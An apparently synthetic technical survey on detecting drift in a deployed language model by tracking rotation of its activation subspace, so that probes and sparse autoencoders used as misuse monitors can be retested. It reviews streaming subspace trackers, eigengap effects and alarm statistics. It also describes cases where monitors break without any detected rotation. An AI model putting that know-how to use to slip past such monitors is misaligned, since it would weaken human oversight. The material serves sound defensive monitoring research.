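# Tracking rotation of a language model's activation subspace to detect drift in deployment

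## What is tracked, and which tools it is meant to protect

Tracking the rotation of a language model's activation subspace is a proposed way to check, while the model is in use, whether the tools that interpret its internal state are still accurate. These tools use the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to report, for instance, that a request looks harmful. Developers fit the tools to one version of the model and one collection of text, but both the model and what people type into it change afterwards. The proposal is to measure how far the activation subspace has rotated and to retest the tools when the rotation is large enough.

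### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of d numbers, called its activation at that layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to this vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The length d, called the model's width, is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B, two of the open models examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026).

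A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Probes are usually linear, with a weight vector w and an offset b, and give an activation x the score w·x + b. Only the component of x along w affects this score, so an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing it. The operator picks a threshold and flags every prompt that scores above it. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google now uses to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini.

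Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUROC do not change, but the share of benign prompts above the old threshold may become several times larger.

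A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, gives a fuller description of an activation than a single score. It has an encoder, which turns the activation into a long list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = Wz + b.

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in activation space for one feature, and the set of columns is called the dictionary. Ideally, a person can say what each feature stands for.

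Both kinds of tool usually stay frozen after fitting. Probes are rarely refitted mostly because fitting one to a successor model means collecting labelled prompts and extracting activations again. An SAE is kept frozen partly to provide a stable reference. *From Weights to Features* (2026), for example, uses a frozen SAE as a fixed coordinate system for measuring how far training has moved a model, and refitting the SAE would change the coordinates too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes an "implicit contract" behind frozen probes that the representation they read will stay stable through routine updates. Duan's benchmark counts a probe as stale when its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70.

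### The active subspace

Take n activations x₁, …, xₙ from one layer, and let μ be their mean. The centred covariance is the d × d matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

For any unit vector u, uᵀCu is the variance of the activations along u. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, ordered by eigenvalue from the largest, λ₁, to the smallest, λ_d. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to all earlier ones. The active subspace is the span of the first k components, with k much smaller than d.

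The difference λₖ − λₖ₊₁ is the eigengap. When it is close to zero, the last direction kept and the first one left out carry almost the same variance, so a trivial change in the data can swap them and rotate the subspace sharply.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, also use the term active subspace, but they compute it from the average of xxᵀ without subtracting the mean. A uniform shift in the activations can therefore rotate their subspace, but not one computed after subtracting the mean.

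### Measuring a turn

Principal angles θ₁, …, θₖ measure how two k-dimensional subspaces differ in orientation. If the columns of the d × k matrices U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases of the reference and current subspaces, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of these angles. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses this definition and credits it to Björck and Golub (1973). An angle near 0° means the subspaces nearly share a direction, while an angle near 90° means one of them contains a direction almost absent from the other.

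A monitor usually needs one number. The projection distance, as Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts*, give it, is

D = √(k − ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This equals √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ), so D runs from 0 for identical subspaces to √k for orthogonal ones. The choice of basis does not matter. Turning the basis vectors around inside their own subspace changes neither the angles nor D.

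Suppose three-dimensional activations have mean zero and variances 9, 4 and 1 along the three axes, and let k = 2. The active subspace is the plane of axes 1 and 2, and the eigengap is 4 − 1 = 3. If the second principal component tilts 30° towards axis 3, the new basis is (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.866, 0.5), so U₁ᵀU₂ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.866. The principal angles are 0° and 30°, and D = √(2 − 1.75) = 0.5.

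Next, we put one probe on each axis, assume these activations are benign and Gaussian, and set each threshold to flag 1% of them. The table gives the share each probe flags after the tilt and after two other changes.

| Change | Principal angles | Probe on axis 1 | Probe on axis 2 | Probe on axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second component tilts 30° towards axis 3 | 0°, 30° | 1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Quarter turn inside the plane of axes 1 and 2 | 0°, 0° | 0.02% | 6.0% | 1% |
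| Mean moves one unit along axis 3 | 0°, 0° | 1% | 1% | 9.2% |

The tilt leaves one probe's flag rate unchanged, halves another's and almost quadruples the last one's. The quarter turn inside the plane and the shift in the mean do more damage to the flag rates, but the principal angles detect neither. The quarter turn maps the plane onto itself, and centring removes the mean before the comparison. Leaving out the centring would not reliably help. Without it, a shift of one unit still goes undetected, while a shift of two units raises the mean square along axis 3 from 1 to 5. This exceeds the 4 along axis 2, so axis 3 replaces axis 2 in the plane and one principal angle jumps to 90°.

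### Where drift comes from

Activations in a running system can change for three quite different reasons.

The weights may change because developers quantize the model (store its weights at lower precision), fine-tune it on new data, or replace it with the next release. If the operator knows the date of the update, they don't need a streaming method, because they can run the same stored prompts through the old and new models and compare the activations directly. Duan advises revalidating probes after any fine-tuning by default, which requires no geometric analysis. A tracker is therefore most useful when nobody announces the change.

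Users may also start sending different kinds of prompts while the weights stay the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, and Lim and colleagues use a switch of language to illustrate their version of the problem. The old and new prompts are no longer paired in this case, so a rotation may reflect only a different mix of ordinary requests.

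The last source of drift is the conversation itself. Each token's activation depends on the text before it, so even with the same weights and the same user, the activations may move after many exchanges into a region that a reference set of single prompts never covered. This is also the hardest setting for estimating a subspace, because one conversation has few tokens relative to d and neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

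In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) lists shifting prompts, model updates and changing contexts among the reasons to monitor deployed models with methods from statistical process control. Xie would base the monitor on observable interactions and treat internal representations as an optional refinement, partly because outsiders often can't access them.

### The procedure and its assumption

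Put together, the proposal runs as follows.

1. When fitting the tools, compute the active subspace of the reference activations at the layer they read, and store its basis U₁.
2. During use, keep a current estimate U₂ with a subspace tracker, an algorithm that updates the basis as each activation arrives and stores no past activations.
3. At regular intervals, compute the principal angles or the projection distance between U₁ and U₂.
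4. Raise an alarm when the distance, or some running statistic built on it, crosses a threshold chosen to keep false alarms rare.
5. After an alarm, test the tools on labelled or otherwise trusted data, then keep, recalibrate or refit them.

Tracking rotation assumes that tools fail when the subspace rotates. The alarm also depends on the converse, that tools keep working as long as the subspace doesn't rotate, because otherwise the absence of an alarm wouldn't show that they still work.

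Lim and colleagues come closest to a mathematical argument for this. They ask how much of an activation is lost when one projects it onto the old subspace instead of the best current one. In terms of the projection distance, with eigenvalues taken from the new uncentred matrix, their bounds are

(λₖ − λₖ₊₁) D² ≤ extra squared loss ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d) D².

In the example above, the tilt gives a lower bound of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and an upper bound of 8 × 0.25 = 2. The true extra loss is 0.75, since the old plane now misses a variance of 1.75 and the best plane would miss 1. So if there is an eigengap and the subspace rotates, the old subspace reconstructs activations worse than the new one. The bounds are relevant to an SAE to the extent that its dictionary is concentrated on the old subspace, but not to whether a probe still separates harmful from benign prompts.

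Probes may depend on directions the tracker leaves out. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found that the directions through which reinforcement learning improves a model's task performance lie mostly outside the high-variance subspace. Those are steering directions, so extending the finding to probes is an inference. If it holds, many probes are like the one on axis 3, which reads a direction outside the tracked plane.

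### Four possible outcomes

"False alarm" here means an alarm raised while the protected tool still works, whether or not the subspace has rotated.

| | Tool broken | Tool still works |
|---|---|---|
| **Subspace turned** | Useful alarm | False alarm |
| **Subspace not turned** | Missed failure | Correct silence |

Published results offer a candidate example for each cell, though few are unambiguous. Rotation alone can break a tool. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an SAE trained on one small transformer failed on copies trained from other random seeds, and a single rotation of their activations restored it. However, separately trained networks differ from each other far more than a model usually differs from its updated version.

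Tsatsos gives an example of how rotation could cause a false alarm. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35° between base models and their successors, but the AUROC of the transferred probes on the main test set changed by at most 0.027. These angles are for a single direction, and the active subspace may have turned more or less.

Tracking rotation would miss a failure in which a tool breaks while the subspace stays roughly in place. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a possible example. After one update, a frozen threshold flagged 15.12% of benign prompts instead of 1.01%, although AUROC hardly changed. Shire and Kim did not measure principal angles, so it is unclear whether the subspace stayed in place. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports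 another possible example, involving sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Raw activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.960 through fine-tuning, while the similarity of the SAE features computed from them fell as low as 0.557.

Quantization is probably a case where the tracker would correctly raise no alarm. Duan found that it lowered the median AUROC of frozen probes by less than 0.01. Such a mild change seems unlikely to rotate the subspace much, though this is a guess.

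### No direct test so far

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published test of the whole procedure on a deployed language model that checks whether its alarms match tool failures. The parts exist separately. *Online Identification and Tracking of Subspaces from Highly Incomplete Information* (2010) showed a tracker following a rotating subspace in simulated data. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) computes principal angles offline between the hidden states of separately fine-tuned translation models. Lim and colleagues connect rotation to the faithfulness of SAEs, also without a tracker or an alarm.

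*Zero-Direction Probing* (Pandey, 2025) is the closest theoretical work. It derives an online tracker and drift thresholds for the directions in which a model's activations have no variance. These directions are at the opposite end of the spectrum from the active subspace. Pandey reports no experiments.

Other monitors track real models, but for different purposes. Cai and colleagues measure intrusion into a fixed principal subspace to predict when reinforcement learning is about to collapse. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) follows seven fixed directions across training checkpoints to look for dangerous behaviour. *The Geometric Canary* scores how stable a model's representation is through post-training. *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang) looks for changes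 in the shape of the cloud of embeddings that incoming text produces.

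## Algorithms that follow a subspace from streaming activations

The procedure needs a basis for the current active subspace that it can update efficiently. Computing the basis from the covariance C of recent activations means storing d² entries, about 16.8 million for d = 4,096, whereas a basis for k = 32 directions has 4,096 × 32 = 131,072. Signal-processing researchers have worked on more efficient methods for decades, for uses such as radar and sonar. *Streaming PCA and Subspace Tracking* (Balzano, Chi and Lu, 2018) surveys these methods.

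Four of the best-known algorithms are Oja's method, GROUSE, PAST and PETRELS. Each keeps a basis U and updates it with every new activation x. All four assume that activations have mean zero, so to follow the centred subspace defined earlier, the operator must also keep a running mean (another 4,096 numbers) and subtract it from each activation before the update.

### Oja's method and GROUSE

An update starts by splitting the activation into a part inside the current subspace and a part outside it:

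a = Uᵀx,  p = Ua,  r = x − p.

The vector a holds k coefficients, p is the projection of x onto the subspace, and r is the residual. Residuals that keep pointing in the same direction are a sign that the subspace should rotate toward it.

Oja's method, which dates from 1982, adds a multiple of x to each basis vector in proportion to its coefficient, then makes the columns orthonormal again:

U ← orth(U + η x aᵀ).

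The step size η sets how far one activation can move the basis. Directions with high variance receive larger additions on average, so if the distribution is fixed and the step size is suitable, the span of U approaches the span of the top k principal components.

The usual way to restore orthonormality is a QR decomposition, which takes about dk² multiply-adds, far more than the rest of the update. When the activations are complete, the update disturbs the orthonormality of the columns only along a, so a single correction in that direction restores it and takes only about dk multiply-adds.

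GROUSE is the tracker from *Online Identification and Tracking of Subspaces from Highly Incomplete Information*. It takes a gradient step on the Grassmannian, the set of all k-dimensional subspaces of d-dimensional space. Geometrically, the step is a rotation. It turns the direction p by the angle

θ = η‖r‖‖p‖

towards the residual r, and leaves the rest of the subspace where it was. A rotation keeps the basis orthonormal, so GROUSE needs no repair step.

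If the current subspace is the plane of axes 1 and 2 in three dimensions and the next activation is x = (0, 2, 1), then the projection onto the plane is p = (0, 2, 0) and the residual is r = (0, 0, 1). GROUSE and Oja's method both leave axis 1 unchanged. With η = 0.05, GROUSE turns axis 2 towards axis 3 by 0.05 × 1 × 2 = 0.1 radians, or 5.7°. Oja's method changes the second basis vector to (0, 1.2, 0.1) before rescaling it, a turn of 4.8°.

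This small difference vanishes in high dimensions. Wang, Eldar and Lu (2018), in *Subspace Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, proved that when the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/d, the principal angles between the true subspace and either method's estimate follow the same curve as d grows. Their simulations with d = 20,000 and k = 4 matched the predicted curve. For activations with thousands of coordinates, the choice between the two methods therefore depends mostly on the computing resources each needs.

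### PAST and PETRELS

Oja's method and GROUSE use one step size for every direction. PAST, short for Projection Approximation Subspace Tracking, adapts the step to the variance along each direction. It treats tracking as a regression problem: find the matrix U that best rebuilds past activations from their coefficients, with older activations counting for less. The loss after n activations is

Σₗ γ^(n−l) ‖xₗ − Uaₗ‖²,

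where γ, slightly below 1, is the forgetting factor. An activation that arrived 1/(1 − γ) steps ago has about 37% of the weight of the newest one, so γ = 0.999 gives a memory of roughly 1,000 activations.

Solving this regression from scratch would require every past activation. Recursive least squares reaches the same solution by carrying forward one k × k matrix M:

M ← (γM⁻¹ + aaᵀ)⁻¹,  U ← U + r aᵀM.

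M is small along directions where the coefficients have been large, so the steps there are small. A standard matrix identity avoids the inversion, which keeps the number of operations per update on the order of dk. PAST doesn't force the columns of U to be orthonormal, so the operator has to orthonormalise a copy before computing principal angles.

*PETRELS* (Chi, Eldar and Calderbank, 2012) extends PAST to vectors with missing entries. It solves a separate regression for each of the d coordinates, using only the observations that include that coordinate. The full version stores a k × k matrix for each coordinate, about 4.2 million numbers in total at the sizes used here, but a simplified version uses a single matrix for all coordinates.

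A language model computes every coordinate of every activation, so the data is complete unless the operator reads only some coordinates to save work. Chi and colleagues point out that with complete data, PETRELS updates all d matrices identically and becomes essentially the same as PAST, so there is no need to keep separate matrices.

### The cost at d = 4,096 and k = 32

The table counts multiply-adds from the update rules. It assumes complete activations except in the PETRELS row, which allows for missing entries.

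| Method | Numbers stored | Multiply-adds per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Oja, with a QR decomposition | 131,072 | 4.5 million |
| Oja, with the shortcut | 131,072 | 0.4 million |
| GROUSE | 131,072 | 0.4 million |
| PAST | 132,096 | 0.4 million |
| PETRELS, full form | 4.3 million | more than 10 million |
| Principal components of the last 1,000 activations, recomputed every 1,000 | 4.1 million | several million |
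| The same, recomputed at every activation | 4.1 million | several billion |

Llama-3.1-8B, which has this width, performs about 8 billion multiply-adds per token, roughly one per parameter. A tracker on one layer would add about 0.005% to that, and even the QR version of Oja's method would add less than 0.1%, so arithmetic is not a serious obstacle. Batching is more of a practical nuisance, because each update depends on the previous one while models process tokens in large batches. The usual remedy is to replace x aᵀ with its average over a batch and update once per batch. Comparing the tracked basis with the reference takes another 4.2 million multiply-adds for the product U₁ᵀU₂, so it makes sense to do it at intervals.

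Recomputing principal components on a sliding window is also practical if the operator does it only occasionally. *Min-Max Grassmannian Optimization for Online Subspace Tracking* (Bharadwaj, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update them with less computation as the window moves. Each time a sample x enters, the method adds xxᵀ to the unscaled covariance, subtracts the same term for the sample that leaves, and updates an approximate set of leading eigenvectors. With the other sizes fixed, the computation per sample grows linearly with d.

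The window has to store its activations to subtract them later, but this removes old data completely. Once 1,000 activations have arrived after a change, a window of 1,000 contains no older data, whereas PAST with γ = 0.999 still gives about 37% of its total weight to activations from before the change.

### The step size: noise against lag

If the subspace is fixed, the operator can shrink the step size toward zero over time and the estimate will settle. A monitor can't do this, because the tracker would eventually stop responding to change. Balzano and colleagues recommend a small constant step for subspaces that move. The estimate then never settles completely, and the operator has to choose between a larger step, which makes the estimate noisier, and a smaller one, which makes it lag further behind the true subspace.

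Xu and Li (2026), in *Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Streaming r-PCA*, show that close to the right subspace, Oja's method follows an almost linear rule. Let φ be a small tilt of one tracked direction towards a direction outside the subspace, and let Δ be the difference in variance between the two. Adding a steady drift of δ per activation to their rule gives

φ ← (1 − ηΔ)φ + η × noise + δ.

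Each activation removes a fraction ηΔ of the tilt, so the tracker has a memory of about 1/(ηΔ) activations. When the subspace drifts, the tracker lags by δ/(ηΔ), so a larger step η reduces the lag. A larger step also increases the variance from noise, which is proportional to η/Δ. A tracked direction can tilt towards any of the thousands of directions outside the subspace, and these small errors add up.

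Suppose 32 directions have variance 1.01 each and all the others have variance 0.01, so the top 32 hold about 44% of the total. The resting angle below comes from the steady state of the high-dimensional formula that Balzano and colleagues give for Oja's method and GROUSE. For the lag, suppose a true direction turns 1° every 1,000 tokens.

| Step size η | Memory in tokens | Resting angle from noise | Projection distance D at rest | Lag |
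|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 24.5° | 2.34 | 0.1° |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 8.2° | 0.81 | 1° |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 2.6° | 0.26 | 10° |

D can be at most √32 ≈ 5.66, so the fastest tracker's D is over 40% of the maximum even though nothing has changed. The slowest tracker is steady, but it lags 10° behind a slow drift and takes tens of thousands of tokens to catch up with a sudden change. This delay is a particular problem for monitoring a single conversation, which may end before a slow tracker has moved much.

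An even larger step size, or more background variance, can make the estimate no better than a random guess. Wang and colleagues derived critical values for these trackers' step size and forgetting factor beyond which this happens.

In one simulation by Balzano and colleagues, a 10-dimensional subspace of a 200-dimensional space rotated slightly at every step, and the algorithms received 30% of the entries. Two incremental methods that rely heavily on old data failed to converge. The others, including Oja's method, GROUSE and PETRELS, converged but were less accurate than on a fixed subspace. These algorithms use past data without predicting the next rotation, so some lag is unavoidable.

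Even without noise, no algorithm could follow an arbitrary change at every step. Narayanamurthy, Daneshpajooh and Vaswani (2018), in *Provable Subspace Tracking from Missing Data and Matrix Completion*, explain this by counting unknowns. At the sizes used here, a new subspace has on the order of 131,072 unknowns and each activation supplies 4,096 numbers, so an exact estimate needs at least 32 activations from the same subspace. Their guarantee assumes that the subspace stays constant for a while between changes. Smaller changes at every step act as noise around a constant subspace, and that noise limits the tracker's accuracy.

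### A guarantee under bounded drift

Most theory for these trackers assumes a fixed subspace. *Ori* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for Oja's method when the subspace moves. It divides the stream into S stages of T updates each. The best subspace may change between stages, but the projection matrices of consecutive subspaces can differ by at most a fixed amount b, which is √2 times the projection distance D.

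Their measure of error is regret: the squared length of the activations that the best subspace of each stage would have captured, minus what the tracker captured. If no activation is longer than 1 and the data are free of added noise, the expected total regret is at most

2√(kd · ST · (k/2 + (S − 1)√k · b)).

Without drift, b is zero and the bound grows with the square root of the number of updates, so the average regret per activation falls towards zero. If b and T stay fixed while the stages continue, the bound grows in proportion to the number of updates, and the average regret need not fall to zero, which is the same lag as before expressed as regret.

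The bound is too loose to use for setting a monitor's threshold. Under these assumptions, regret can never exceed 1 per activation. With d = 4,096 and k = 32, the bound drops below that only after about 8.4 million activations, even without drift. If the target moves by b = 0.1 between stages, each stage has to last about 300,000 activations before the long-run bound is informative. The assumptions are also odd for a result about drift, because all the data come from one fixed distribution, whose best subspace would not move.

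Luo and colleagues developed the method to save memory in training, and they used it to follow the subspace of the gradients rather than the activations. They measured how much that subspace moved over ten training steps of a 60-million-parameter model. After an initial phase, the average squared cosine of the principal angles settled between 0.55 and 0.75, or a typical angle of 30° to 42°. They call this slow drift because random subspaces would overlap far less, but in monitoring it would have to count as a large rotation.

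### Error bars for the tracked subspace

An operator who sees a rotation of 8° needs to know whether the tracker would show 8° anyway. Xu and Li provide tools for this when the subspace is fixed and the observations are independent. They find that, up to logarithmic factors, the sine of the largest principal angle after n observations is at most of order

(λ₁ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)) · ν · √(k/n),

where ν is small when there is little variance outside the subspace compared with inside it. They also show that in large samples the errors are approximately Gaussian, and they give a formula for their covariance.

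Since that covariance depends on unknown quantities, Xu and Li estimate the spread by running perturbed copies of the tracker on the same stream, without storing past observations. Each copy multiplies every update by a random weight. For example, if the weights are 0 or 2 with equal probability, each copy skips about half the observations and counts the others twice. The spread of the copies around the main tracker approximates the main tracker's spread around the true subspace.

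In simulations with 2,000 Gaussian observations, 100 dimensions and k = 3, the 95% confidence regions contained the true value 91.4% to 94.8% of the time on average. Coverage was best when the variance outside the subspace decayed quickly.

Error bars that assume a fixed subspace are still useful for a monitor because they describe how the tracker behaves when there is no drift, which an operator needs to know to control false alarms. The assumption of independent data is harder to meet, since tokens in a conversation depend on one another. Xu and Li leave dependent data for future work.

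Scale is also a problem. At d = 4,096 and k = 32, the 200 copies used in the simulations would require storing about 26 million numbers, more than the full covariance matrix that streaming methods are meant to avoid. Xu and Li prove the approximation under a condition that, for Gaussian data, can require n to be much larger than d^(3/2), which is 262,144 activations at this d. A busy service processes that many tokens quickly, but a single conversation rarely contains that many.

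### Why a small eigengap makes the estimate swing

The eigengap λₖ − λₖ₊₁ is in the denominator of Xu and Li's error rate for a reason that applies to every method, including recomputing principal components from scratch. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a result from 1970, limits how far the top eigenvectors of a matrix can turn when the matrix changes slightly. If Ĉ is an estimate of the covariance C, a common form of the theorem gives

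D ≤ 2√k · ‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁),

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value and D is the projection distance between the true and estimated subspaces. With a large gap, a small error in the covariance can only cause a small rotation. With a tiny gap, the bound permits almost any rotation.

A small example shows that such rotations do happen. Return to the earlier case with variances 9, 4 and 1 and k = 2, and suppose that sampling error gives the estimated covariance a spurious entry of 0.1 between axes 2 and 3. The second principal component then tilts by

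½ arctan(2 × 0.1 / (4 − 1)) = 1.9°.

If the third variance is raised from 1 to 3.9, the same error of 0.1 produces a tilt of ½ arctan(0.2 / 0.1) = 31.7°. For about 1,560 independent Gaussian observations with these variances, an error of 0.1 is one standard deviation, so two samples from the same unchanged model could easily give subspaces that differ by 30° or more.

The swing is also almost harmless. Tilting the second component by 31.7° loses 0.1 × sin²(31.7°) ≈ 0.03 of the 13 units of variance that the best plane captures. A sparse autoencoder that depended on this plane would reconstruct activations about as well as before, so an alarm would be false.

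k should therefore be set at a large drop in the eigenvalues. The common rule of keeping enough directions to explain some percentage of the variance may put the cut between two nearly equal eigenvalues. A simple check is to split the reference activations into two random halves by prompt, compute the top k components of each half and measure D between them. If D is large, that k would be a poor choice for monitoring, whatever share of the variance it explains.

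Some layers may have no clear drop between neighbouring eigenvalues. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which has a width of 1,024, and found that covering 95% of the variance at the last layer took about 690 directions in healthy runs. When variance is spread this widely, neighbouring eigenvalues are likely to be close together. In such a layer it would be safer to track how much variance the reference subspace still captures, because replacing one direction with another of nearly equal variance barely changes that amount.

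Luo and colleagues use a variant called Oja++ partly because its convergence rate does not depend on the eigengap. But no algorithm can make up for a missing gap, because if two directions have the same variance, the data do not determine which of them belongs in the subspace. Without a gap, the subspace can be guaranteed to capture nearly the maximum variance, but not to stay the same.

### Massive activations and normalisation

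In many transformers, a few coordinates take enormous values, called massive activations, on a few tokens, often including the first token of a prompt. Because variance depends on squared values, a few such tokens can dominate the covariance. For example, if one token in 100 has an activation vector of length 1,000, always in the same direction, and the others have vectors of length 10, the rare tokens account for about 99% of the total variance.

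Wang measured the effect on an unmodified copy of Qwen3-0.6B, using about 31,000 tokens from 256 stored texts. Layer 14 is halfway through the model's 28 layers. Wang's normalisation rescales every token's activation to the same length, √d, before the covariance is computed. The effective rank in the table is the number of equally strong directions that would spread the variance as widely as the actual spectrum does.

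| Layer | Normalised per token | Share of variance in the top direction | Effective rank (of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | No | 99.5% | 1.06 |
| 14 | Yes | 5.8% | 309 |
| Last | No | 13.4% | 193 |
| Last | Yes | 13.1% | 192 |

Normalisation changes layer 14 a lot but hardly affects the last layer, because Wang took the last layer's activations after the model's final normalisation, which had already given the token vectors similar lengths.

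On raw activations from layer 14, a tracker with k = 1 would follow the massive direction. The eigengap would be huge and the estimate extremely stable, but this would be weak evidence that the rest of the representation was stable. Users could switch to another language or subject, and the subspace would barely turn as long as the same few tokens produced the same huge values.

A tracker with k = 32 would include 31 more directions, but these share at most 0.5% of the variance. Oja's method would have trouble finding them because its step size η must be small enough to keep it stable along the top direction, and any gap in variance among the remaining directions is at least 199 times smaller than the top variance λ₁. If ηλ₁ = 0.1, correcting a tilt among those directions takes at least 2,000 tokens, and probably far more. GROUSE has a similar weakness, since its rotation angle depends on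 ‖r‖‖p‖ and one massive token could rotate the subspace a long way. PAST is less sensitive because it scales its steps by the variance along each direction, but one of its 32 directions would still be taken up by the massive activations.

After normalisation, every token has the same total weight. The top direction holds 5.8% of the variance, and the tracker follows the directions along which ordinary tokens differ, which is much closer to what a monitor should watch. But the variance is now spread more evenly across directions, so a small eigengap is more of a concern. The tracker also no longer detects changes in the length of activations, which affect a probe fitted to raw activations. If all activations grew by 20%, the probe's scores w·x + b would change but the normalised subspace would not.

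The audit covers one small model, and the percentages will differ for other models. But it takes little work to repeat, and an operator should look at the top eigenvalues of the chosen layer before setting up a tracker, because both the choice of k and the meaning of a rotation depend on them.

### Tracking real activations during training

*OASIS* (Choudhary, Saxena and Roy, 2026) is the closest thing to a field test of these algorithms on language-model activations. It tracks a subspace during training to save memory. Training normally stores every layer's activations for the backward pass. OASIS stores only their coordinates in the tracked subspace, which it updates after each batch with a version of Oja's rule.

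OASIS divides the step size by the size of the batch's covariance matrix, which keeps the updates stable in layers with large activations, and it makes the basis orthonormal again after every update. Both steps would also be useful in a monitor. Like Lim and colleagues' method, however, OASIS does not subtract the mean.

Choudhary and colleagues used this approach to fine-tune Llama-2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, on the GSM8K set of school math problems. With 32 tracked directions, the model reached 39.1% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for ordinary full fine-tuning, and peak memory fell from 95 to 48 gigabytes.

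Choudhary and colleagues also measured how far the subspace moved between consecutive training steps, using the projection distance divided by √k. The movement stayed above zero throughout fine-tuning. When they trained models of 130 and 350 million parameters from scratch, it fell at first and then levelled off above zero. They conclude that the activation subspace never settles on a fixed basis.

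The weights change at every training step, so some real movement is likely, but the measurement can't show how much. A tracker with a constant step size keeps moving even if the true subspace is fixed, as the resting angles above illustrate, and a basis computed separately from each batch would also vary. Separating drift from noise would require running the same tracker on the same kind of batches with the weights frozen, then subtracting the movement measured there.

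Choudhary and colleagues compared tracking with periodic recomputation, which calculates principal components from scratch at fixed intervals and keeps them until the next calculation. On GSM8K with Llama-2 7B, periodic recomputation gave lower accuracy than tracking for every interval and number of directions they tried. Training loss also fell faster with tracking.

The comparison measured task accuracy and training loss but not tracking error, so it is evidence that a continuously updated subspace is more useful for training, but not that it is closer to the true subspace. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the weakness of recomputation partly to noisy statistics from individual batches, whereas Oja's method retains information from earlier batches. A sliding window over many batches would also use earlier data, so the result does not show whether a monitor should use a tracker or a window.

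The step size affected accuracy here too, with the best result at a rescaled step size of about 0.1. Very small steps adapted too slowly, and very large ones also reduced accuracy. The paper suggests a step that grows when the subspace moves quickly and shrinks when it settles. This would need care in a monitor, because a burst of noise could enlarge the step and make the subspace appear to rotate more.

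Differences between training and deployment limit how much of this carries over. The weights of a deployed model stay fixed between updates, so any movement comes from the inputs, the conversation or noise in the tracker. A deployed monitor also lacks the training loss, which shows at every step whether a given step size is working. The operator would therefore have to tune the tracker on recorded traffic from a period when the tools were known to work, and measure how far the subspace appears to rotate when it should not.

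## From subspace movement to an alarm: test statistics and false-alarm rates

A tracker's estimate never matches the reference exactly, even when nothing has changed, so the operator needs a rule for how much movement should raise an alarm. Statisticians judge such rules by their average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations before a false alarm, and their detection delay, the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. In this section, a false alarm is one raised when the distribution of activations has not changed, whether or not the tools still work.

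### What to measure

The largest principal angle measures how far the most displaced direction has turned, while the projection distance D combines the turns of all k directions. With k = 32, D is 0.5 whether a single direction turns 30° or all 32 turn about 5°, but the largest angle differs between the two cases.

A sharp turn of one direction is also easier to see in the largest angle than in D. The tracker with step size 0.001 in the previous section has a baseline angle of 8.2° and a baseline D of 0.81. If one direction then actually turns 30°, the largest angle rises to about 31°, but D rises only to about 0.95. However, the largest angle follows whichever direction the data determine worst, so it may always be large when the eigengap is small.

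Energy outside the reference subspace needs no tracker. For each centred activation x, the monitor computes

‖x‖² − ‖U₁ᵀx‖²,

which takes about 135,000 multiply-adds at d = 4,096 and k = 32. There is a new value for every activation, so there is no lag. But the value also includes the noise from more than 4,000 directions, which can hide a small turn.

A fourth option is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the last w activations, computed after removing each activation's component in the reference subspace. This eigenvalue rises when variance appears in a new direction. Without the removal step, it does not measure rotation, because a subspace can rotate while the eigenvalues of the covariance stay the same.

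In *Sequential Subspace Changepoint Detection*, Xie, Xie and Moustakides (2018) compare this test with their own method, Subspace-CUSUM. It adapts CUSUM, a much older test that requires the operator to know the new direction in advance. Subspace-CUSUM instead estimates that direction and accumulates evidence along it.

### CUSUM when the new direction is known

Suppose activations are independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero, and that before the change they have variance σ² in every direction. The change adds variance θ along a unit vector u, so the covariance goes from σ²I to σ²I + θuuᵀ, which statisticians call a spiked covariance. The ratio ρ = θ/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio.

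CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios. If f₀ and f₁ are the densities before and after the change, the ratio for one activation is

log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) = ½ xᵀ[(σ²I)⁻¹ − (σ²I + θuuᵀ)⁻¹]x − ½ log(|σ²I + θuuᵀ| / |σ²I|).

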